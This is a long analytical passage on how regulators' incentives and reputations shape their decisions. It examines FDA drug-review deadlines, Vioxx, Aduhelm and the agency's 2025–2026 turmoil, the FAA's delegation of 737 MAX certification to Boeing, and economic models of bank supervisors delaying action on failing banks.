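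The deadline limited how long the FDA could take to decide, but the agency could meet it by rejecting a drug as well as by approving it. A rejection also returned the work to the company, often with less risk to the agency's reputation. Pressure to approve came from patient groups and companies, which had supported the fee law because they wanted new drugs sooner and would hardly have accepted a series of on-time rejections.

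### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) used records of new drugs submitted between 1950 and 2005 to examine whether review deadlines had changed the timing of approvals. They then compared the later safety of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with that of drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

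The FDA disputed this at once. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal, and Clark Nardinelli and other FDA officials challenged the data in print. Carpenter and his co-authors then published a correction. The fuller study that Carpenter completed with other colleagues in 2012 is therefore more reliable.

It first examines the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the chance of approval for a drug still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, there was no similar pattern around six months. Approvals of standard drugs clustered in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth after it changed to 10. This shift is hard to explain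 by anything other than the deadline.

The safety comparison covers 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. It controls for the disease, the company's experience, how many earlier drugs treated the same condition, whether the drug had priority status, and the year.

| Later event | Odds for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 |
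| New black-box warning | 3.27 |
| Maker discontinues a dosage form | 1.54 (not statistically significant) |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so these ratios are not quite the same as "times as likely". For instance, if 3% of other drugs were eventually withdrawn, an odds ratio of 6.92 would imply that about 18% of the deadline group were. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. Because withdrawals are rare, the estimate for them is very imprecise, with a standard error consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 1.5 to 32. For black-box warnings, the range is about 1.2 to 8.7.

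The difficulty of some drugs cannot fully explain this pattern. Difficult drugs may both take longer to review and cause more problems later, but the comparison group includes the drugs that overran their deadlines, presumably including many of the hardest. Carpenter and colleagues also matched drugs with similar characteristics and got similar results. They could not rule out a hidden difference between the groups, and they accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm by getting useful drugs to patients sooner.

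The end of a review is a bad time to rush because staff are then settling the wording of the label, which tells doctors about the main risks, and may still want outside advice. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to debate applications. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs.

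### Vioxx and the difficulty of changing course

A hasty approval does less harm if the agency reacts quickly when problems appear, but the FDA did not do so with Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. It approved the drug in May 1999 after a six-month priority review. In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 people found roughly four times as many heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx as among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, which the trial could neither confirm nor rule out because it had no placebo group.

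The FDA consulted its advisers in February 2001, but the new label warning did not appear until April 2002. Merck itself took Vioxx off the market in September 2004, after a trial with a placebo group found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. That November, David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told a Senate committee that Vioxx might have caused between 88,000 and 139,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

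Even on that estimate, hardly any individual victim could be sure that Vioxx was to blame, because heart attacks are common among the older people who take painkillers. Thalidomide, by contrast, had caused unusual limb defects that doctors could connect with a single drug. A drug that makes a common illness more common can do enormous harm before anyone can identify a particular victim, so the victims of wrongful approval are not always easier to see than the victims of delay.

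Graham also complained that when an approved drug proved dangerous, the office that had approved it decided what to do, while safety staff could only advise. Officials in that office have to consider whether their own decision was a mistake. If a recall does nothing to repair an agency's reputation, as Carpenter's model assumes, they have reason to be slow both to approve drugs and to recall them.

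Graham was a party to the dispute, and the delay has other explanations. Until Congress gave it the power in 2007, the FDA could not order a company to change a label, so it had to negotiate the wording with Merck. Companies also withheld information. According to *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions*, three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines over four drugs, including Vioxx, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. An agency that learns it has been misled can blame the company, which ought to make a reversal easier.

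Criticism can also change how fast the agency acts. Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2013), in *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, linked the speed of its action against companies to prominent threats to its reputation, which a staff shortage alone would not explain. The content of the criticism should matter too, since an agency has reason to act quickly if it is accused of ignoring dangers and to recheck its case if it is accused of harassing companies. Before 2004, patients and companies had complained for years that the FDA was too slow to approve drugs, and few people outside medicine were asking why it was slow to restrict them.

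### The studies that companies promised

Approving a drug on early evidence is reasonable if the company goes on to collect the rest of the evidence. In *Development Times, Clinical Testing, Postmarket Follow-up, and Safety Risks* (2014), Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg tracked the 20 drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Companies had tested effectiveness in a median of 104 patients for the drugs that went through expedited review, compared with 580 for the others. The FDA had asked for 85 follow-up studies across all 20 drugs. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of these commitments, or 31%.

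Some studies are unfinished for good reasons. They may need many years to show an effect, or patients may be unwilling to join a trial in which they could get a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. But a company already selling its product gains little from a trial that might show it does not work. The FDA also has little to gain, since a failed trial would oblige it to take a medicine away from patients who believe in it. Outsiders are unlikely to complain about a missing result because they don't know what it would have been.

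### Aduhelm

The FDA faced most of these pressures at once when it approved Aduhelm (aducanumab), Biogen's treatment for Alzheimer's disease. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, the company concluded that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

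In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the primary evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. The agency's statistical reviewer also opposed approval. On 7 June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway through the accelerated route, using the removal of amyloid as the surrogate. At the November meeting, officials had told the committee that they were not using amyloid as a surrogate.

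Three committee members resigned, including the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, who called the decision probably the worst approval in recent American history. The FDA sometimes departs from its advisers, but usually to be more cautious than they are, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 review. Public consultation can shield the agency from blame, but here the experts it had chosen had rejected the evidence.

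Two House committees investigated, and their staff reported in December 2022 that the approval process was "rife with irregularities". The staff counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges between Biogen and the FDA in the year from July 2019. The company and the agency had also worked together on the briefing document for the advisers. The FDA had considered ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route after about three weeks of review.

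Such close cooperation looks like capture, and may have been. But Carpenter's account of patient pressure would also have predicted a quick approval. About six million Americans had Alzheimer's, the FDA had approved no new type of drug for it since 2003, and the Alzheimer's Association, the largest patient group, campaigned for approval. Officials may also have sincerely believed that amyloid was a good target. That belief was not foolish, since a later drug that removes amyloid, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a completed trial. But it does not excuse approving Aduhelm before Biogen had comparable evidence.

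The decision turned out badly for almost everyone involved. Biogen first charged $56,000 a year for the drug. In the trials, about 40% of patients on the high dose had swelling or small bleeds in the brain, though most of them had no symptoms. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, limited coverage largely to people in clinical trials, which ended most of the demand. The FDA had given Biogen until 2030 to complete a confirmatory trial, but in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end that trial, so patients never found out from it whether the drug helped them. By then Congress had given the FDA clearer power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

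### Rejections and reversals in 2025 and 2026

The agency has been unusually unstable since Marty Makary, a surgeon and critic of American policy during the Covid pandemic, became commissioner in March 2025. A week after the Senate confirmed him, mass firings left hundreds of posts vacant. Within a year, almost all senior career officials had resigned, retired or lost their jobs, and the main drug centre had gone through six directors (Perrone, 2026, *FDA Commissioner Dr. Marty Makary announced his resignation after a rocky year*, Associated Press).

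Makary wanted faster reviews, but his deputy Vinay Prasad, who ran the centre for vaccines and gene therapies, was strict about some products. In the summer of 2025, Prasad's centre demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after two patients who could no longer walk died of liver damage. Families protested, and the FDA let the company resume treating patients who could still walk. Fierce Biotech's *uniQure's ballyhooed gene therapy for Huntington's hits FDA roadblock* credits the Duchenne community with forcing the change. Prasad lost his job in July, partly because of the outcry, and returned within about a month.

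In February 2026 Prasad refused to consider Moderna's application for a flu vaccine because he objected to the comparison vaccine used in its trial. Moderna said it would formally challenge the decision and asked the White House to intervene. Days later the FDA accepted the application.

The FDA reversed itself twice more after Prasad left in April and Makary resigned on 12 May. It had rejected Replimune's melanoma treatment in July 2025 and again in April 2026. By the end of May it had agreed on a way forward and promised to give the new application priority, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA reverses course on 2 therapies*. The second reversal concerned uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease, which the company had tested in about two dozen patients. FDA officials had backed away from a plan to accept those results as the basis for an application, but in June they agreed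 to accept them, according to BioSpace's *UniQure plans Q3 submission for Huntington's gene therapy after FDA reverses course*. Analysts quoted by Pharmaceutical Technology described an agency "largely in caretaker mode" that had become more flexible.

The Replimune and uniQure decisions are weak evidence that complaints change officials' minds, because the officials in charge had also changed. Elevidys and Moderna are better evidence, because the same commissioner was in charge before and after each reversal and little had changed except the amount of protest. Neither reversal was necessarily a mistake, though. Some companies had received rejections or demands for new trials after FDA staff had accepted their plans, and an agency that goes back on an agreement ought to listen to objections. Prasad was not behind every unpopular rejection. Richard Pazdur, a career official who led the agency's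 cancer work, reportedly played a key role in Replimune's first one.

Complaints also helped bring down Makary. Biotech executives and investors took their frustration over rejections to the White House and the office of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., according to The New York Times' *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* (2026). Anti-abortion groups accused Makary of delaying a review of the abortion pill mifepristone, and vaping executives told President Trump that the commissioner was blocking their products. A federal health official said in NHPR's *FDA commissioner resigns after tumultuous tenure* (2026) that "it came down to the fruit-flavored vape issue". In November, Makary publicly accused the White House of giving in to industry lobbyists, according to Raw Story's *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims*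 (2026). As a dismissed official, he has an obvious interest in that version of events, but it fits the earlier reports.

Replacing Makary has proved difficult. The White House nominated Heidi Overton, one of its policy aides, then withdrew the nomination in November. Overton had lost support in the Senate over her views on vaccines, abortion drugs and flavoured vapes (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*). Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, then resigned, effective 4 December. Kennedy replaced him with Sara Brenner, a physician whom *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief* (Bettelheim, 2026) calls a vaccine sceptic. Some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). An acting head is easier to replace than a confirmed one,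 and has less reason to risk a fight over an unpopular rejection.

The most direct attempt to speed up approval in this period is the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which Makary announced in June 2025. A company whose product serves the "national interest" can get a decision in one or two months. In Newsday's *FDA turmoil* (2026), former FDA official Michael Blum and law professor Edward Rubin object that Congress never authorised the programme, its selection criteria are undefined and political appointees can choose who benefits. Pazdur, who briefly ran the drug centre, also warned of political influence. At a public hearing in June 2026, several companies with vouchers praised the programme but acknowledged that many details remained vague, while public health experts asked the FDA to abandon or revise it.

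### Whose complaints count

AIDS activists had little access to the people in charge in 1988, so they showed the public the harm caused by delay and changed what people blamed the FDA for. Public protest of this kind works through the agency's reputation. In 2026 vaping executives could complain to the president directly. A private complaint to a politician who can dismiss the commissioner works even if the agency's reputation is untouched, so political control or capture explains it better than concern for reputation does. The Duchenne families fall in between, since they protested in public when the agency's leaders were already politically vulnerable.

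These groups all had a specific grievance and enough organisation to press it. A company with a rejection letter knows exactly what it has lost, as does a patient who has read about a promising drug. Leaver's utility regulators leaned towards the firm because only the firm would complain, and the FDA has often faced a similar imbalance since the 1980s. The people on the other side seldom know they are affected. They include future patients who will take a drug without knowing whether it works, and people whose heart attacks nobody will connect with a painkiller. Experts sometimes speak for them, with mixed results. The FDA overrode its advisers on Aduhelm. But a dozen former commissioners denounced a vaccine overhaul that Prasad proposed in November 2025, and it had still not gone ahead when Makary left.

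Companies also have an advantage in telling the public why the FDA turned them down. In July 2025 the agency published more than 200 past rejection letters. Its announcement, *FDA Embraces Radical Transparency by Publishing Complete Response Letters*, cited an earlier analysis by FDA researchers, which found that companies left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness when they announced a rejection. In September 2025 the agency said it would release new letters promptly, which lets reporters and patients read its reasons while the company is still objecting.

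## The FAA, Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, has to approve a new aircraft before it can carry passengers, just as the FDA has to approve a new drug. But the FAA leaves most of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. In 2018 and 2019 two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Investigators then asked why the FAA had approved the design, and why it had let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash.

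### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

A new design needs a type certificate. The manufacturer proposes tests, calculations or simulations to show that the aircraft meets each safety rule. Someone then has to examine the results and formally find that the aircraft complies. FAA engineers make some of these findings and delegate the rest. Each aircraft built also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design. For the MAX, Boeing applied to amend the original 737's type certificate, which dated from 1967.

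The FAA has delegated checks for more than 50 years, and regulators in other countries do the same. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the product best. In principle, the agency checks new or safety-critical features itself and delegates routine ones.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of how the FAA delegated certification work to Boeing. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt directly with an FAA official. In 2005 it created a system that lets a large manufacturer appoint and manage its own representatives. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, and they dealt with the FAA's experts through Boeing managers. In a November 2016 company survey, 39%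 of the representatives who replied said they had experienced "undue pressure".

### The duty to promote aviation

Congress created the FAA in 1958 to promote civil aviation as well as make it safe, so part of its job was to help airlines and manufacturers grow. This became embarrassing in May 1996, when a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. Officials first assured the public that the airline was safe, but a month later it stopped flying under pressure from the FAA. That October, Congress removed the duty to promote air commerce. The legislators who negotiated the change said they did not expect it to affect how the FAA worked. They wanted to address a public perception that the agency's two duties conflicted.

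Manufacturers were still the audience that certification officials met every day, while passengers had little reason to think about certification until an aircraft crashed. In a survey the FAA commissioned in late 2019, many safety staff still said their senior leaders were too concerned with the industry's business goals. Politicians also continued to celebrate Boeing's successes. In October 2026 the transportation secretary presented the certificate for the largest version of the MAX at Boeing's factory, according to the Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026).

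### What the FAA knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft pointing too steeply upwards. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and it could activate repeatedly.

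The FAA knew that MCAS existed but not how dangerous it could be. According to the House committee, Boeing decided in 2013 to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. A representative who was supposed to act for the FAA approved this. A Boeing test pilot had already taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects a response within four seconds. Boeing mentioned the test in six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA.

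In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. FAA test pilots knew about the change because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell the office that supervised Boeing or the office that set pilot training. At about the same time, the training office agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA originally kept the review of MCAS safety documents for its own engineers but later delegated it to Boeing. Delegation grew across the project, from 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Its certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the first crash, according to an account of the government's inquiry in Insurance Journal (2020).

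### A forecast of 15 more crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times. About a week later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that warned of "possible impact with terrain", according to a hearing memo for the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). The directive told pilots to use an existing emergency procedure but did not name MCAS. By then the FAA had decided that the permanent solution was to redesign the software.

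In early December, FAA staff estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged, assuming pilots followed the directive. They expected the fleet to reach 4,800 aircraft and forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during its 30-year life. The FAA let the MAX keep flying and expected Boeing to have new software by July 2019.

The House committee calls this gambling with public safety, but on the FAA's own figures, the chance of another crash before the new software arrived was only about 2% to 5%. The forecast covered between 72,000 and 144,000 aircraft-years, depending on how quickly the fleet grew. If an average of 400 aircraft flew for the seven months before July, they would account for about 230 of those.

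That estimate depended on the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the expected number of crashes before July would be ten times higher, between a quarter and a half. Officials had some reason to doubt the assumption even without Boeing's simulator test. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed, and the pilots that day regained control only after an off-duty colleague in the cockpit told them which switches to use. But neither crew had known about MCAS, and the directive should have made later crews better prepared.

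The House committee could not establish which senior officials knew about the forecast. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, said he was not familiar with its details. In February 2019 he and his colleagues told the committee's leaders that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". An internal draft review that month found that Boeing had broken no rules. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between October and March, bringing the fleet to 387.

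### The second crash and the grounding

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. The next day the FAA told other countries that it had no data to justify taking action. By 12 March, China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the aircraft. That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said that the agency saw no basis for a grounding and that no other regulator had given it data to justify one.

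On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed FAA officials that the two aircraft had followed similar paths. It also told them that a part found in the Ethiopian wreckage showed the wing flaps had been up, the position in which MCAS could activate. Canada grounded the MAX that day, citing satellite data, and the FAA grounded it at 3 p.m.

The FAA had better evidence than it had the day before, but the other regulators had acted without it because they wanted proof that the aircraft was safe. The FAA requires that proof from a manufacturer before certifying an aircraft, yet after two similar crashes in five months it was asking for proof that this one was dangerous.

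### Three explanations for the FAA's decisions

A lack of staff and information best explains why the FAA originally certified the 737 MAX. An international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA's Boeing office had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, six of them senior, to oversee 1,500 Boeing representatives. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

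This was partly the FAA's own choice. In February 2017 its staff unions warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60%. Ignorance also can't explain why the MAX kept flying after December 2018, when the FAA knew that MCAS needed a redesign and had itself forecast further crashes.

The House committee's preferred explanation is regulatory capture. Its best evidence concerns the MAX's rudder cable, which debris from a broken engine could damage. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, recommended against accepting the design, but senior managers accepted it. This flaw played no part in the crashes. Bahrami also left the FAA in 2013 to work for a trade association that represented Boeing, and returned in July 2017, after the MAX's certification. In the FAA's survey, 56% of certification staff who replied said that outside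 pressure interfered with safety decisions. However, only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

Boeing's secrecy complicates the argument that it had captured the FAA. A company that controlled its regulator would have had little need to disguise MCAS, and Boeing evidently expected some FAA officials to demand more work if they understood the new system. The evidence fits a narrower kind of capture, in which Boeing had more influence over the FAA's senior managers than over its engineers.

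Concern for reputation could explain why the FAA did not ground the MAX after the Lion Air crash. Grounding it would have meant admitting that the world's leading aircraft certifier had approved an unsafe design. The agency emphasised pilots' responses instead. Two months after the second crash, Elwell was still reminding foreign regulators that American airlines had suffered one fatality in ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee later found that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes.

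But the FAA had reversed itself quickly before. In January 2013 it grounded Boeing's 787 Dreamliner nine days after the first of two battery incidents, although nobody had died and the FAA had certified the aircraft less than 18 months earlier. The fault was obviously in the aircraft, and the first fire had happened at Boston's airport. The first MAX crash happened on the other side of the world, to an airline that the European Union had banned from its airspace until 2016, and officials could blame the pilots. The contrast suggests that the FAA was more afraid to admit a mistake when someone else might plausibly be responsible.

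Even this is an inference, since no published document shows FAA officials discussing the agency's reputation when they decided to keep the MAX flying. Bahrami told the House committee that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things, and he may well have believed it. An official who trusted the assumption about pilots would also have weighed a small chance of disaster against a costly, embarrassing grounding. Someone who cared only about the public interest might have made the same choice with the same figures.

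### Foreign regulators stop deferring

The grounding lasted 20 months. Working with foreign regulators and independent panels, the FAA identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the accidents, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Boeing rewrote the software to use both flight control computers at once, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to return to service in November 2020.

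Until then, other countries had usually accepted American certification with limited checks of their own. For the MAX, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did its own review and test flights, and waited until January 2021 to approve the aircraft's return. Chinese airlines did not resume flights until 2023. EASA also objected that the MAX had only two of the sensors that had fed MCAS, and pressed for a third source of data. Canadian officials wanted pilots to be able to switch off a false stall warning that shook the controls and could distract them. The version of the MAX that the FAA certified in October 2026 has an enhanced sensor system, according to Boeing (2026).

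Foreign regulators had become a more demanding audience. They employ engineers who can check the FAA's work, and they can bar aircraft it has approved from their airspace. Their reviews delay manufacturers and repeat some of the FAA's work, but there was good reason for them. The Senate committee found that, during the effort to return the MAX to service, Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

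In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA a direct role in approving individual company representatives, made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work, and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA could still delegate certification work, but it had to check assumptions about how pilots would respond before delegating certain critical decisions. Two months later, the inspector general found that the FAA still lacked thorough oversight of Boeing's representatives and was struggling with limited engineering resources (Insurance Journal, *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog*, 2021).

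### The door plug and the production cap

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

This time the FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day. Within three weeks it had also capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. In June the agency's head, Michael Whitaker, told senators that it had been too hands-off before the accident and had relied too much on auditing paperwork. The inspector general had similarly found in 2015 that the FAA's checks on delegated work often turned up minor paperwork errors instead of serious safety problems.

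This tougher response fits the reputation theory better than the capture theory, although the agency also had new leaders and a new law by then. The decision was also easier than the one in 2018 because the accident happened in the United States, nobody could blame the pilots, and airlines could inspect the panels and return the aircraft to service within weeks.

The FAA relaxed its restrictions in stages, raising the production limit to 42 planes a month in October 2025 and approving a rate of 47 in May 2026. By July, Boeing was studying further increases, according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026).

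The FAA also gave Boeing back the right to issue airworthiness certificates. The agency had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing certify some of these aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. In July 2026 the agency said Boeing could certify all of them from the following week, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*. The decision followed an eight-month safety review, according to Walsh (2026) in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*.

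By late 2026 Boeing could build about a quarter more MAX aircraft a month than the original cap had allowed, and its own staff were again certifying them as they left the factory. The FAA may have allowed this simply because Boeing's factories had improved. But the FAA would also find it easier to relax its oversight as public attention faded. A published record of the defects inspectors found would help outsiders tell these explanations apart.

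### Delegation and the fall in airline deaths

The strongest argument for delegation is that flying became very safe while the FAA relied on it. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. In August of that year the agency said that deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, while the country had more than 10 million commercial flights a year.

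These figures show that a regulator can delegate a great deal and still have a very low death rate, but not that delegation caused the improvement, since better collision warnings, pilot training and reporting of near misses also helped. They also count only deaths in the United States or on American airlines, so they exclude the 346 people killed in the two MAX crashes. The long run without a major American airline crash ended in January 2025, when a regional jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, but that accident was not a failure of aircraft certification.

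The House committee argues that the good safety record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. Bertelli and Busuioc similarly argue that politicians inspect an admired agency less closely, though in this case the agency's own officials were among the admirers. A record built on older aircraft is also weak evidence that a new feature like MCAS is safe.

Delegation works as well as it does partly because airlines and manufacturers suffer badly from crashes. An airline loses passengers, crew and an expensive aircraft, and it may lose customers for years. Boeing put the cost of the MAX grounding at about $20 billion. Its chief executive lost his job in December 2019, and in January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Crashes are sudden and public, and independent investigators usually find the cause, so a manufacturer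 cannot count on escaping blame. An FAA official can therefore usually assume that the company wants its aircraft to be safe.

That did not stop Boeing from taking a risk with MCAS, because it could see the cost of delay much more clearly than the chance of a crash. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots, and telling the FAA more about MCAS might have led to that requirement. A manufacturer has even less to fear from a mistake when the harm is hard to trace to its product, as it was for most Vioxx patients who had heart attacks, so a regulator has less reason to trust the manufacturer's employees to do the checking.

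## Bank supervisors who saw problems and held back

A bank can be close to failure for a year while only its managers and supervisors know, so supervisors can put off dealing with a problem without anyone outside noticing. Economists have modelled why they might delay, and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 left an unusually detailed record of supervisors doing so.

### Why bank supervision is confidential

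Examiners read a bank's internal reports, question its managers and check whether it could survive a bad year. American examiners grade each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, exposure to market prices and liquidity (its ability to pay customers who want their money back). When they see a weakness, they tell the bank in writing what to fix. If the bank does not fix it, they can lower its grade, negotiate an informal agreement or issue a formal order. Under some proposals, officials would supervise AI companies in a similar way.

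Most of this is secret, and a bank generally may not reveal even its own grade. Banks promise to repay depositors on demand, but most of the money is in loans and bonds, so even a sound bank could not repay everyone in a day. The United States insures deposits up to $250,000. Customers with more than that have good reason to withdraw their money at the first hint of trouble, before others do, so a public warning about a bank can cause it to fail.

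Secrecy also affects what supervisors get blamed for. Outsiders don't see the problems that examiners quietly fix or tolerate, but they do see when a bank fails, and investigators then review the examiners' files.

### A regulator who wants to look competent

*Self-Interested Bank Regulation* (Boot and Thakor, 1993) models a regulator that cares about its own reputation as well as the public's money. The regulator knows how well it monitors banks, but outsiders do not. When it privately learns that a bank is in trouble, it must decide whether to close the bank. Closing it would reveal that it got into trouble under the regulator's supervision, while a bank left open might recover before anyone finds out. The regulator therefore closes failing banks too late.

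A simplified version shows the size of the bias. Suppose closing the bank now would recover an amount *L*. Leaving it open gives a chance *q* of recovering a larger amount *V*, and otherwise nothing. The public is better off with closure if *L* is more than *qV*. But the regulator also loses *K* in reputation if the trouble becomes public, which is certain if it closes the bank and has a probability of only 1 − *q* if it waits. It will close the bank only if

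*L* − *K* > *qV* − (1 − *q*)*K*, or *L* > *q*(*V* + *K*)

If *L* is 60, *V* is 100 and *q* is one half, closing the bank recovers 60 and waiting recovers 50 on average. But if *K* is 30, the regulator will close the bank only if closure recovers at least 65, so it waits.

This assumes that outsiders blame the regulator equally for an early closure and a late failure. If outsiders learned that the regulator had known about the problem, and punished it twice as hard for waiting, its expected loss of reputation would be 30 either way, and it would close the bank. Publishing the files after a failure can therefore reduce forbearance if officials expect them to be published.

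### When hiding a problem could be best

Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, contrast Boot and Thakor's selfish regulator, whose forbearance never benefits society, with one that has no career to protect and wants only to maximise the economy's output. In their model, neither the regulator nor anyone else knows how good it is. The regulator licenses one bank and later a second. The banks do not lend to each other, their investments are unrelated, and there is no deposit insurance. Depositors can judge a bank only by their opinion of the regulator that licensed it.

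In a hypothetical example that fits the model, a good regulator's banks are sound 90% of the time and a bad regulator's 50%. A sound bank's investments pay off 90% of the time and an unsound bank's 50%. Depositors can keep $100 safely at home, or put it in a bank and get $125 if the investments pay off and nothing if they don't. If the probability that the regulator is good is α, the deposit returns 87.5 + 20α dollars on average, so depositors use the bank only if α is above 62.5%.

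Society gains slightly more than depositors do, because the banker also earns a fee. If the investments return $130 and monitoring them costs a sound bank $2, the average social return is 90 + 20α, and banks are worth having when α is above 50%. When α is between 50% and 62.5%, depositors stay away from banks that would benefit society.

Suppose depositors initially think there is a 70% chance that the regulator is good, and then the first bank fails. Banks fail 14% of the time under a good regulator and 30% under a bad one, so by Bayes' rule the chance that the regulator is good drops to 52%. Depositors then refuse to use the second bank, although they have learned nothing about it directly and it is still worth having.

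The case for secrecy arises when the regulator can audit the first bank and close it. Suppose α, the probability depositors assign to the regulator being good, is 85%, and a good regulator's audit detects an unsound bank 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a bad one's. Closing an unsound bank recovers $66, while leaving it open recovers $65 on average. But closure proves that the regulator licensed an unsound bank, which cuts α to about 58%. Because audits limit their losses, depositors now need α to be only about 60%, but 58% is still too low, so they abandon the second bank, which would have added about $1.70 to society's income. If the regulator keeps quiet and leaves the first bank open, society loses $1 but keeps the $1.70. Even if the first bank later fails, α falls only to about 73%, because depositors may put the failure down to bad luck.

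Morrison and White argue that secrecy helps only moderately trusted regulators. A highly trusted regulator can close a bank openly without frightening anyone. A poorly trusted one should have to be open, because depositors will use its banks only if they know it will close the bad ones. Even for regulators in between, secrecy helps only if they really are acting for the public. This condition is a serious limitation, because a selfish regulator would also claim to be protecting public confidence, and nobody could check the claim with the files closed.

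Their main example compares British banks. Depositors queued to withdraw money from Northern Rock in September 2007 after the Bank of England's support became public. Two larger banks, HBOS and RBS, received secret emergency loans the following year and did not have a similar run. Secrecy may have helped, but the government also announced a huge public rescue of the banking system within days of the secret loans, which probably reassured depositors.

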